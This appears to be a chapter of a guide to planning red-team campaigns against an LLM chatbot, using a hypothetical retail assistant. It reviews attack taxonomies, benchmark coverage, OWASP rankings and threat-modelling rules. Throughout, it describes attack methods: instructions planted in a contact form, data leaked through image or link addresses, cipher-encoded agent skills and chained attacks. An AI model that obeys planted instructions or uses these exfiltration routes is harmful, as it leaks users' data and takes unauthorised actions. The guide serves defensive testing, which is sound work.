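OWASP's broad entries give a tester little idea of how many methods each contains. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed list from the research literature. They work at Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42.

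The researchers collected 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026 and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack on a model in use, which produced 6,366 mentions. Many were the same attack under different names, so they merged the duplicates, leaving 2,521 groups. GCG, which computes a string of odd-looking characters that gets a model to comply, had the most names, with 29 across 376 papers.

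The researchers then sorted the groups into 507 types. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106, which include instructions hidden in calendar invitations, from the wider security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. Of the 507 types, 77 are ways of producing attacks, such as having one model write prompts against another, so "507 attacks" would overstate what the list contains.

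Finally, Iyer and colleagues placed every type in a grid of four targets by six techniques. They took the targets from STRIDE, a checklist that security engineers use for conventional software. Its letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They kept four of these six threats, matching tampering to bypassing the model's safety training and elevation of privilege to hijacking its tools.

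The techniques differ in which defence they get past. Instruction overrides defeat the rule that the operator's instructions outrank the user's. Persuasion gets around the model's safety training, and disguised text, such as an encoded request, gets past filters. Other attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards designed for text. Indirect injection exploits the model's failure to separate outside data from instructions. Attacks on model internals interfere with how the model computes its answer.

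In the grid below, an asterisk marks each cell that at least one of six public benchmarks tests.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 | 68 |
| Data theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 | 35 |
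| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 types, or 74.4%. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and tool hijacking if it succeeds when the model takes an action. Getting the chatbot to write a rude limerick would be a safety bypass, and getting it to issue an unauthorised refund would be tool hijacking. So most of the types would mainly embarrass the retailer, and far fewer would cost it money.

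Safety bypass fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in the papers in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16%.

### What the public benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues used the grid to check which attacks the public benchmarks cover. They concentrated on HarmBench, which has 18 methods for getting models to produce harmful content, and on two benchmarks for agents with tools. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, and AgentDojo has 629 test cases.

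HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four cells in the safety row, two of them only partly, and shares none with the other two benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, indirect injection for tool hijacking and for data theft, although the researchers describe the three benchmarks as having no overlapping cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

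None of the six includes a test of service disruption, partly because they evaluate what a model writes, and an attack on the service can succeed while the answer stays correct. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack called OverThink that made models use up to 46 times as many tokens in their reasoning without spoiling their answers. Another, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with only five requests a minute. A benchmark that checked only the text would miss OverThink, and the shop would pay for the extra tokens. To detect it, the retailer's testers would have to record the tokens, time and cost of each reply as well as its content.

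The benchmarks also leave out attacks on model internals, such as activation steering, which changes the numerical values inside a model as it writes. This gap matters less to the retailer because its customers don't have the access these attacks require.

### How much the 25% figure means

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. This figure gives every cell the same weight, so the 125 types of safety bypass with disguised text count no more than the single type of service disruption with disguised text. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or about 80%, and span three of the four targets.

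Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell count because, as they correctly argue, the number of types in a cell mostly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it. That number also depends on how finely the attacks are divided. Sixty of the types each contain ten or more techniques, and one type, for altered images, contains 126 attacks. But the cell count depends on how the grid is drawn, and a different grid would give a different percentage.

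Even the 80% is generous, because it counts a cell as covered if a benchmark includes any attack from it. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly, the share of types drops to 55% and the share of cells to 17%. None of these changes affects the finding about service disruption, because none of the benchmarks tests for it.

In the data-theft row, the grid contains no types for indirect injection, yet the audit counts two benchmarks as testing that cell. This happened because the researchers placed attacks in two ways. They placed HarmBench's methods by finding the matching types and looking up their cells. Many attacks in the agent benchmarks had no matching type, so the researchers placed them directly, by how the attack worked and what it was for. Without that cell, the benchmarks would reach 5 of 24 cells, or 21%.

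The empty cell is probably there because Iyer and colleagues filed the attacks that belong in it under tool hijacking, where they put 45 of their 49 types of indirect injection. They describe the cell as a gap in the literature, which is hard to believe because 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases are about stealing data, and EchoLeak was the same kind of attack against a real product. The kettle attack also belongs in the empty cell, so a team that picked its tests from the types listed for data theft would miss it.

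The other boundaries are uncertain too. When two experts separately classified 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. They had particular trouble with information disclosure, where they placed 6 of the 15 samples in different cells. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 80.5% of a sample of 200. Differences of a few types between the smaller cells therefore mean little.

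The grid also leaves out attacks on training. The researchers found 414 types and excluded them because an attacker needs quite different access to carry them out. This omission is sensible for a retailer that rents its model, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' chats would need to add those attacks back.

Leaving out spoofing and repudiation is harder to defend. Iyer and colleagues state that neither applies to attacks on a model in use, but the man in SecureFlag's example was spoofing when he posed as a premium customer through a chatbot. OWASP also treats identity spoofing as a threat in its guide to agents, and believes that checklists like STRIDE need to be extended for AI. Repudiation could matter as well. If a customer denies asking for a refund, the retailer needs a record of who asked and what the assistant did.

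The collection of 932 papers is incomplete. The researchers checked it against another survey, which cited 26 papers on relevant attacks, and found only 8 of them in the collection. The taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them. The list of types is therefore probably more complete than the list of papers, at least for attacks that researchers write about. Criminals don't usually publish their attacks, and a company's private tests may cover cells that the public benchmarks miss.

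### What a list can do for a campaign

Published lists help a team remember attacks it would otherwise overlook. For example, a retailer worried about refund fraud might never think of puzzles that are expensive for the chatbot to answer, which the sixth OWASP entry covers. Lists also provide names that people outside the team recognise. The 2026 edition of the OWASP list has an appendix that links each entry to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a tester can record a finding under one name and the compliance department can look up the others.

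The published lists are much less help in deciding which attacks matter. The retailer won't learn from them that its contact form feeds strangers' messages into other people's chats, or that its chat window loads images. The number of types in a cell and the number of papers about an attack don't measure the harm it would do to the retailer. Some entries aren't attacks a tester can run. Checking the supply chain means inspecting the software and its origins, and the quickest test for excessive agency may be to read the list of permissions.

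A long list can also make limited testing look thorough. If the retailer's team ran only the kettle attack, it could claim to have tested four of OWASP's ten entries, or 40%. On Iyer and colleagues' grid, the same attack would cover one of 24 cells, or about 4%. A coverage claim means little unless the team names the list and edition it used and explains how much testing an entry needed to count as covered.

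## From the product and the attacker's goals to a set of categories

A security team can work out which attack categories apply from what it knows about its product, such as who can write in the contact form and what the refund tool checks. The team draws the product's data flows, names the outcomes it wants to prevent, traces the paths an attacker could take to each outcome, and removes the paths that aren't possible in the product. It then puts the remaining paths into a table of goals against categories.

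### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows the parts of a product, with arrows for the data that passes between them. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends following a request through every component until the answer comes back. The team also writes down its assumptions, such as how the software identifies the customer making a request. A chatbot's diagram should show who can write text that the model reads, what the model can look up, and what it can change or send.

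The retail assistant's model reads text from five main sources:

| Text the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The retailer's staff |
| Help articles | The retailer's staff |
| Current chat | The customer |
| Contact-form messages | Anyone with a web browser |
| Order records | The retailer's software, and customers who type a name, an address or a delivery note |

A customer can type anything in a delivery note, and the model reads the note when the assistant looks up the order. This risk is easy to overlook because order records look like the company's own data.

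The assistant can reply to the customer, look up an order and issue a refund. It can also send data to an attacker's server, because the chat window loads images from any address the model writes. Nobody at the retailer thinks of this as one of the assistant's tools, so the team would find it only by tracing a reply to the customer's screen.

Arrows that cross a trust boundary are possible attack paths. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight boundaries in a healthcare system and assumes that data moving within a boundary is safe. This assumption saves a lot of work, but a badly placed boundary can hide an attack. For example, the retailer's search index holds both help articles and contact-form messages. If the team drew one boundary around the whole index, it would treat a stranger's message as trusted text.

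Boundaries also show when to split a category in two. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs AI agents, splits tampering because an attacker's data can cross two boundaries. One component puts text into the prompt, another handles the model's tool requests, and a check in one doesn't protect the other. The retailer should separate direct and indirect prompt injection for the same reason, since a filter on the chat box doesn't examine messages that arrive through the contact form.

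OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises teams to trace each path from untrusted text to a harmful action, then find the independent boundary that limits the damage. It also recommends identifying the worst outcome an agent can complete before someone or something else has to decide. The code behind the retail assistant's refund tool rejects sums over $50, but unless it also limits the number of refunds, the assistant can keep issuing them, so the worst outcome is larger than a single $50 refund.

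### Working backwards from harm

After testing more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing harmful outcomes first, then working backwards to the paths that lead to them. They consider what the system can do and where people use it. The same model would be far more dangerous summarising patient records than helping someone write stories. Their advice comes from experience, and they don't report a comparison with teams that started from attack techniques.

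Their scheme describes an attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. In the example of the scammer and the email assistant, the system is the assistant, the technique is the hidden instruction, and the impact might be malware on the victim's computer. An attack can combine several techniques and weaknesses, and one weakness may need more than one fix. A planner fills in the impact first, although the scheme lists it last.

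Suppose the retailer wants to prevent unauthorised refunds. The refund tool issues a refund when it accepts a request, so the team asks how an attacker could get a request accepted. The tool's code checks the amount, but the model decides whether the goods arrived damaged. A customer could persuade the model to ignore the rule about damage. He could also plant a contact-form message stating that everyone who bought a certain kettle is owed a refund, then open a chat and ask about his kettle. Or he might find a flaw in the website that lets him send a request directly to the tool.

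He could also falsely claim that his kettle is broken. That would work on a human agent too, so the security campaign can leave it out, and the retailer should deal with it in its refund policy, perhaps by asking for a photo.

Security engineers often draw these paths as an attack tree, with the goal at the root. Some branches are alternatives, and others list conditions that must all hold. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare tree, an attacker can poison the model only if he can reach the training data, the operator is still training the model, and the checks on the data are weak. If any condition is false, the team can cut the branch. The retailer doesn't train its model, so it can cut this one.

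AWS writes each threat as a sentence with fixed parts: who attacks, what access they have, what they do, what happens as a result, and which asset is harmed. For the retailer, one sentence might be "An outsider who can submit the contact form can plant instructions that send a customer's address to his server, which exposes the order records." If the team can't fill in one of the parts, it hasn't yet shown that the attack path exists.

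### Attacks the model can't understand

Some attacks rely on abilities that the target model may lack. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A large model may be able to read Base64, but a small one may not. If it can't, testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports dropping a Base64 test for Llama-3.1-8B because the model couldn't decode the text. None of the models in the study could decode ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along.

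This rule goes out of date quickly. Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits If AI Agents Know How*, tested a similar letter-shifting cipher a few months later by hiding encoded instructions in "skills", add-on files that describe how an agent should do a task. When a second skill explained the cipher, four open models with 26 to 31 billion parameters recovered the full instruction in 47% to 84% of cases. When the researchers removed that skill and told the models only that the line was in cipher, the range was 17% to 83%. A model's ability to read a code can therefore depend on what else the product gives it.

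A model that fails to decode a message may not have tried. In the same experiments, GPT-6 Sol attempted to decode the simple cipher in 33% of cases and recovered the instruction in 26%. When the message had a second layer of encryption and came with a script to undo that layer, those figures rose to 98% and 94%. The model still had to read the simple cipher in the harder version, so it was clearly able to.

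A model can also decode an instruction without obeying it. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 78% of the instructions in the simple cipher but carried out only 6%. Weaker models may also be less useful to an attacker after a successful jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that complex ciphers reduced the performance of less capable models the most.

For the retailer, this rule removes attack methods but no categories, because an attacker whose encoded message fails can send the same instructions in plain English through the contact form. The retailer also rents its model, and the next version may decode messages that the current one can't.

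### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If any of these is missing, a planner can remove data theft by prompt injection from the table. The retail assistant has all three, in its order records, public contact form and a chat window that loads images, so data theft stays in the table.

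The rule covers only data theft. A customer can plant a message that triggers a refund to themselves without sending any information outside.

An assessor can also easily assume that a product lacks a feature it has. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agent that closely resembles the kettle attack. Researchers put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the AI about that enquiry, the AI put email addresses into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data.

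In another case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such an email could load external images and leak data. A team should therefore follow every output to the place where somebody opens it before ruling out the outward channel. For example, the retailer could limit images to its own domain, but it would still have to check links that customers might click.

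### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers actions as well as data theft. An agent should have no more than two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the developer should find another reliable way to check its actions.

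The retail assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' messages, can see orders and can pay refunds. Under the rule, the retailer would have to remove one of these abilities or have someone approve the assistant's actions. For a product with only two of the properties, planners could remove the most damaging prompt injection paths.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to a diagram that labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe", because an agent can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the rule counts access to any sensitive system, not just private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". If the retailer removed the order lookup but kept the refund tool, the assistant would therefore still have all three properties, because a system that pays out money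 is sensitive.

Human approval can fail as well. Willison reports a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, the testers changed the command in one permission request to a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and an employee who approves a few refunds a day may pay more attention than someone who clicks "OK" every few minutes. Even so, the team should test a path that ends in human approval before removing that path from the assessment.

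Meta states that the rule doesn't cover some risks, including wrong answers and excessive privileges. Suppose a scammer submits a contact-form message with a false phone number for returns. The assistant could repeat the number without touching an order, paying a refund or contacting an outside server. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT has a similar limit. According to Willison, it restricts outgoing requests, but a planted instruction can still make an answer less accurate.

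Both rules work best when the user is the person to protect. With a public chatbot, the user may be the attacker, who can read the stolen data in the reply. If the retailer stopped its chat window from loading images, the kettle attack would fail, but a customer who got the assistant to look up a stranger's order could still read the address in his own chat.

A good test result is no reason to remove a path either. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the automatic mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Whatever the result, the agent read untrusted text and could act on it, so the category belongs in the table before testers measure resistance to the attack.

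### The retail assistant's table

The table below uses the eight attacker goals already identified for the retailer. "Direct" means an attack in the category could achieve the goal through the product's existing tools and weaknesses. "Step" means it would help another attack succeed, and "n/a" means the team found no useful path.

Nagaraja and Bahsi use similar labels, with an extra one for paths that work only in unusual conditions. They label each attack separately for each risk, because the same attack can directly cause one harm and only contribute to another. In their healthcare system, tampering with the model could directly cause a wrong diagnosis but only indirectly lead to an unauthorised procedure.

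| Goal | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Extracting hidden text | Planting false information | Costly requests | Ordinary software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal other people's data | Step | Direct | Direct | Step | n/a | n/a | Direct |
| Trigger unauthorised actions | Step | Direct | Direct | Step | Step | n/a | Direct |
| Obtain forbidden content | Direct | Step | Step | Step | n/a | n/a | n/a |
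| Extract a promise or embarrass the retailer | Direct | Direct | Direct | Step | Direct | n/a | n/a |
| Use the computing budget | n/a | Direct | n/a | n/a | n/a | Step | Direct |
| Stop the service | n/a | n/a | Direct | n/a | n/a | Direct | Direct |
| Copy the model | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Reach other users | n/a | n/a | Direct | Step | Direct | n/a | Direct |

The table has columns for attacks, not for weaknesses such as excessive agency. For example, the order lookup can access every customer's orders, which makes several attacks worse. Following Microsoft's scheme, the team records this access as a weakness, and the table lists the attacks that exploit it.

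Planting false information has its own column because it doesn't require any instructions to the model. A message with a false returns number looks like ordinary text, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it. False information can also support refund fraud. A customer could submit several complaints about a batch of broken kettles and then claim that his came from the same batch.

Some cells in the table depend on details the team would have to confirm. The table marks indirect injection as a step towards forbidden content because a customer could put a jailbreak in the contact form and then ask about it in the chat. This would help him only if the retailer filters the chat box but not the messages the search returns. If it filters neither, he could simply type the jailbreak into the chat.

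### Checking the table both ways

If a row has no direct route, either the goal doesn't apply or the team has forgotten a category. Copying the model is the only such row here, and the team can drop it.

The team should also look for harms that have no row because nobody would cause them deliberately. Nagaraja and Bahsi include a risk that information from one patient's session leaks into another's. The retailer's software resends the conversation with every message, so a bug could attach the wrong customer's conversation and show an honest customer a stranger's address. The team can test for this under ordinary software flaws.

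A column without a direct route also needs a closer look. On this product, extracting hidden text only supports other attacks, so it doesn't need a large set of tests of its own. The testers can try it at the start of a refund or data-theft attack.

The team should record what it left out. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists the threats it excluded alongside the reasons. The retailer could add the change that would bring each one back:

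| Excluded attack | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model through repeated queries | Rivals can rent the same model | The retailer trains its own model |
| Poisoning the training data | The retailer does no training | It fine-tunes a model on customer chats |
| Changing the model's internal values | Customers can't reach them | It runs a model on a server that outsiders can reach |
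| Hiding instructions in images | The assistant accepts only text | Customers can upload photos of damaged goods |

Photo uploads would be a natural next feature for a shop that refunds damaged goods. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when they placed the instructions over an image. The retailer couldn't assume that its results for typed messages also applied to photos.

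### Adding a tool that reads web pages

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant open web pages so that it can answer questions from a manufacturer's manual. The model can then read text from anyone who controls one of those pages. It can also send information out, because a web address can contain data and the site's owner sees every address a visitor requests.

| Goal and category | Before | After |
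|---|---|---|
| Steal data by indirect injection | Direct: instructions arrive through the contact form and data leaves through an image | Direct: instructions can also arrive on a web page, and data can leave in a requested address |
| Obtain forbidden content by indirect injection | Step | Direct: a customer asks the assistant to read out a page he wrote |
| Stop the service with costly requests | Direct: customers send them | Direct: a page can also send endless text |
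| Steal data through ordinary software flaws | Direct: the order lookup or website has a flaw | Direct: the web tool may also open addresses inside the retailer's network |
| Attack other websites | Not in the table | Direct: someone gets the assistant to send them repeated requests |

The new goal adds a row, but only one existing mark changes, from "Step" to "Direct". Most of the added risk comes from new paths in cells already marked "Direct". The team should therefore note in each cell how an attack gets in and how data gets out. Otherwise it might reuse last year's tests and never open a web page.

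Limiting which pages the tool can open helps, but the limits need testing. Anthropic allowed Claude's page-reading tool to open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an attacker couldn't just tell it to visit an address containing stolen data. It could also follow links on pages it had opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

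AWS recommends reviewing the threat model whenever a new feature significantly changes the data flows. The retailer could keep most of its diagram and rework the paths that pass through the new web tool.

### Chains of attacks

A team that tests each cell separately can miss an attack that passes through several of them. Microsoft's testers needed three steps for the attack that began with prompts in a less common language and ended with private data. Separate tests might have produced a short list of function names, a harmless-looking script and a working code runner, none of which would have seemed very serious alone.

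*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into seven stages. The attacker gets instructions into the text the model reads, overcomes the model's refusals, and finds out what the system can do. The attacker may then make the instructions persist, control them remotely, and spread them to other systems or users, before stealing data or taking some other action. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

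The researchers examined 36 prominent studies and incidents. In their abstract, they count at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they count 15 or more. They also found that attacks had grown from three stages to five over three years. These figures show that researchers and attackers have built many long attack chains, but not how often a retailer would face one, because prominent cases are probably more elaborate than ordinary attacks.

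A tester can use the retailer's table to find attack chains by starting with a "Step" cell and continuing to a "Direct" cell in the same row. For data theft, the tester could get the assistant to reveal its tools' names, then use those names in a contact-form message that requests an order and sends the address out through an image.

If the first step fails, the testers should still test the remaining steps, for example by giving themselves the tool names or placing a message directly in the search results. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output. On that assumption, the retailer needs to know whether the order lookup, the refund code and the chat window would limit the damage if the model failed.

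### Ordinary software flaws

An attacker can reach five of the eight goals for the retailer directly through ordinary software flaws, the same number as through indirect injection. For example, an attacker who finds an order page without a permission check can read customers' addresses there without using the chatbot. Testers who tried only prompts could report that the assistant protects those addresses and miss that the website exposes them.

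The AI parts of a product can also expose old flaws, as in the video-processing service that Microsoft tested. Its developers updated the outdated component and moved it to an isolated environment so another flaw in it would do less harm. A retail assistant that opened web pages would need the same isolation.

Some flaws don't involve the model's behaviour at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack that used token lengths to reconstruct private replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, even though the traffic was encrypted. The fix was to send the data more securely, and no change to the system prompt would have helped.

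A chatbot team may not have the skills to look for all this, and a conventional penetration test may already cover the website. The column should still stay in the table, with the name of whoever is responsible for testing it. Otherwise the chatbot testers and the website testers may each assume the other has checked the refund tool.

### Starting from a standard list

A team could skip most of this work and start from the OWASP Top 10. The results would be easier to compare between products, or between this year's campaign and last year's. If the retailer bought a second chatbot for its suppliers, it could report both under the same ten headings, whereas tables derived from each product might have different columns. The scores still wouldn't be directly comparable unless the tests were similar too, because "prompt injection" could mean five attempts on one product and five hundred on the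 other.

A standard list also helps a team notice risks it wouldn't think of itself. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published threat-modelling methods to a real business system that uses LLMs to process customers' emails and write market reports. They then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. All three methods missed supply chain problems, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. One also missed prompt injection, even though the system reads emails from outsiders.

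Seven of the system's developers read the findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't on its own have noticed that data could leak through cloud services. These developers knew the product best, so knowing a system well doesn't guarantee identifying all its risks.

The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP entries. They left out doubtful matches, which may have made the methods look worse. They also used the list as the standard for completeness, so they couldn't have found threats missing from it. All three methods have their own catalogues of threats, whereas a team that works backwards from an unauthorised refund would probably notice that the model can pay out money, even if the team has never heard of excessive agency.

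The retailer can get most of both benefits by making its own table first and then going through a list. OpenAI's guide contains eight classes of attack and failure, including tampering with controls and audit records, which the retailer's table doesn't cover. Suppose the refund tool saves a reason that the model writes. A customer who talked the assistant into a refund could also have it record that the kettle arrived smashed, and the claim would look valid to anyone who reviewed the payment later. The team would add this as a step towards unauthorised refunds, and its testers would check the saved record as well as the payment.

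## Ranking the categories and leaving some out

Six of the seven attack categories in the retail assistant's table lead directly to some harm, and six is probably more than a short campaign can test well. Security teams usually rank such a list by multiplying an estimate of how likely each attack is by an estimate of how much harm it would do.

### Likelihood times impact

The clearest version of this score uses money. The likelihood is the chance that attackers cause the damage at least once in a year, and the impact is what the damage would cost. Multiplying them gives an expected annual loss. Here are invented figures for three of the retailer's categories:

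| Category and outcome | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection exposes customers' addresses | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Direct prompt injection wins unauthorised refunds | 60% | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Costly requests run up the model bill | 30% | $8,000 | $2,400 |

The retailer can base the refund figures on the refund fraud it saw before it had a chatbot. The 5% figure for indirect prompt injection is a guess, because the retailer doesn't know of anyone who has planted instructions in its contact form. If the true figure is 1%, the expected loss drops to $2,000 and indirect prompt injection falls from first place to last. Its expected loss equals that of refund fraud at 3% and that of costly requests at 1.2%. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance by thought alone, so the team shouldn't treat the order as settled.

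It helps to write down a range for each likelihood and work out the value at which the ranking would change. If the range includes that value, the uncertainty is a reason to test. A day of planting messages in the contact form would resolve much of the team's uncertainty by showing whether the assistant obeys them, whereas a day on refund fraud might only confirm that some customers try it.

Many teams instead score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, which is quicker but can change the ranking. A team might give indirect injection 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and direct injection 4 and 2. Multiplying the scores ranks direct injection higher, 8 to 5, although the table gives it the smaller expected loss. This happens because the impact scores differ only by a factor of 2.5, while the costs they represent differ by a factor of 20.

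A category can also have more than one bad outcome. Indirect injection can send customers to a fake returns page as well as expose their addresses. The team should add up the expected losses without counting the same loss under two categories.

### Estimating the two numbers

Impact is usually easier to estimate, because the retailer knows what its tools can do. For agents, OWASP suggests looking at how much the system can do on its own, whether the effects last beyond one session, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo them. The kettle attack is serious on two of these counts, because the planted message keeps working until someone deletes it, and nobody can take back an address once it has reached a stranger's server. A false refund costs the retailer $50 and has no further effect.

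The retailer can sometimes lower the impact before it tests anything. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told the security firm ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to one record instead of the whole database turns a breach into "a log entry". He would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. If the retailer restricted the order lookup to the customer in the current chat, it would need to lower the $200,000 estimate.

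OWASP advises testers rating likelihood to assume that attackers already know the attacks. The likelihood is therefore high wherever an attacker can type directly into the system. For an indirect injection, it depends on whether the attacker can find a way in and plant text unnoticed. The retailer's contact form is public, so an attacker faces few obstacles if no one reads the messages before they enter the search index.

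A filter that catches many rewordings of an attack should lower the estimate only a little, because it mostly stops people who are playing around, and attackers have tools that produce more rewordings. An alarm can matter more if somebody responds in time. The same guidance warns against dismissing a rare but severe outcome just because testers seldom see it.

All this helps a team judge whether an attacker could succeed, but not how many will try. To estimate that, teams often use records of past incidents.

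### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 was the first edition to use incident data. Its compilers collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project behind the list, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The incident data counted for a quarter of the final ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

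With those weights, incidents can move an entry up or down but can't easily overturn a strong vote. Suppose, for simplicity, that votes and incidents each give a score from 0 to 100. A risk with the top vote and no incidents would score 75. The risk with the most incidents would need a vote score of at least 67 to overtake it.

Prompt injection came first in the vote and first in the final list, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top on incidents, which Invicti describes as the widest gap in the list. Misinformation moved up only two places, from ninth to seventh.

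The votes and incidents matched on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, argued in a statement released by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that companies can use this agreement to decide where to start. Zenity sells security for AI agents, but this limited argument is sound because two imperfect measures that agree are better evidence than either alone. For the retailer, the agreement is a reason to examine early on why the order lookup can read every customer's orders.

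The figures are harder to use as likelihoods. An entry in a vulnerability database records a flaw that may never have been used in an attack. *genai incidents*, a separate public index, counts research demonstrations and red-team findings alongside real breaches. The OWASP total also doesn't show how many products were exposed to each risk or for how long, so it can't be converted into a rate.

### Why so few prompt injections are on record

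OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", writing in the 2026 document that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted by Infosecurity Magazine). Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation. In his view, the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has gone wrong, so the two can differ and both be right.

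This may well be part of the answer, but it fits awkwardly with Wilson's comment to the same outlet that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The two claims can both be true if the software around the model limits what a fooled model can do. But one could use the defence argument to explain away a lack of recorded attacks for any risk that people worry about. Supporting it requires evidence of attacks that defences stopped, which a database of successful attacks can't provide.

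Under-reporting would also produce a low count. A shop that pays out a few false refunds may not notice them, and has no obvious reason to report them to a public database. Victims also notice some failures more than others. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may complain, as Jake Moffatt did about Air Canada, but a woman whose address leaks through an invisible image won't complain because she doesn't know it happened. This difference could explain why the record contains many cases of misinformation and very few of prompt injection.

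The evidence is firmer for poor attribution, where an attack is recorded under another name. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 security advisories mentioning LLM-related software that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. An advisory has fields for the affected package, the severity and the type of coding error, but none for whether a model was involved. In one case, an attacker's prompt shaped the input to a tool, and the software ran that input as a command. The label "command injection" would accurately describe such a flaw but leave out the prompt.

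Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using OWASP's 2025 list and allowing several labels for each:

| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
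| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection came third here, with 18 advisories. Ten of them also involved excessive agency, ten involved improper output handling, and seven involved both, so at least 13 had another label. If a database allowed only one label per flaw, the prompt injection count could fall from 18 to five for the same flaws.

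Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incidents but doesn't appear in this sample. A wrong answer isn't normally a flaw in a software package, so nobody would file an advisory about it. OWASP's misinformation incidents probably came mainly from the AI-harm database. A category's rank in incident data therefore depends partly on which databases the compilers chose and how much each contributed.

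The advisories have their own bias because they describe flaws in open-source packages, which helps explain why supply chain came first. They also don't show whether anyone exploited the flaws. Shifat and colleagues found candidates by searching for terms such as "llm" and "openai", so they would have missed advisories without those terms.

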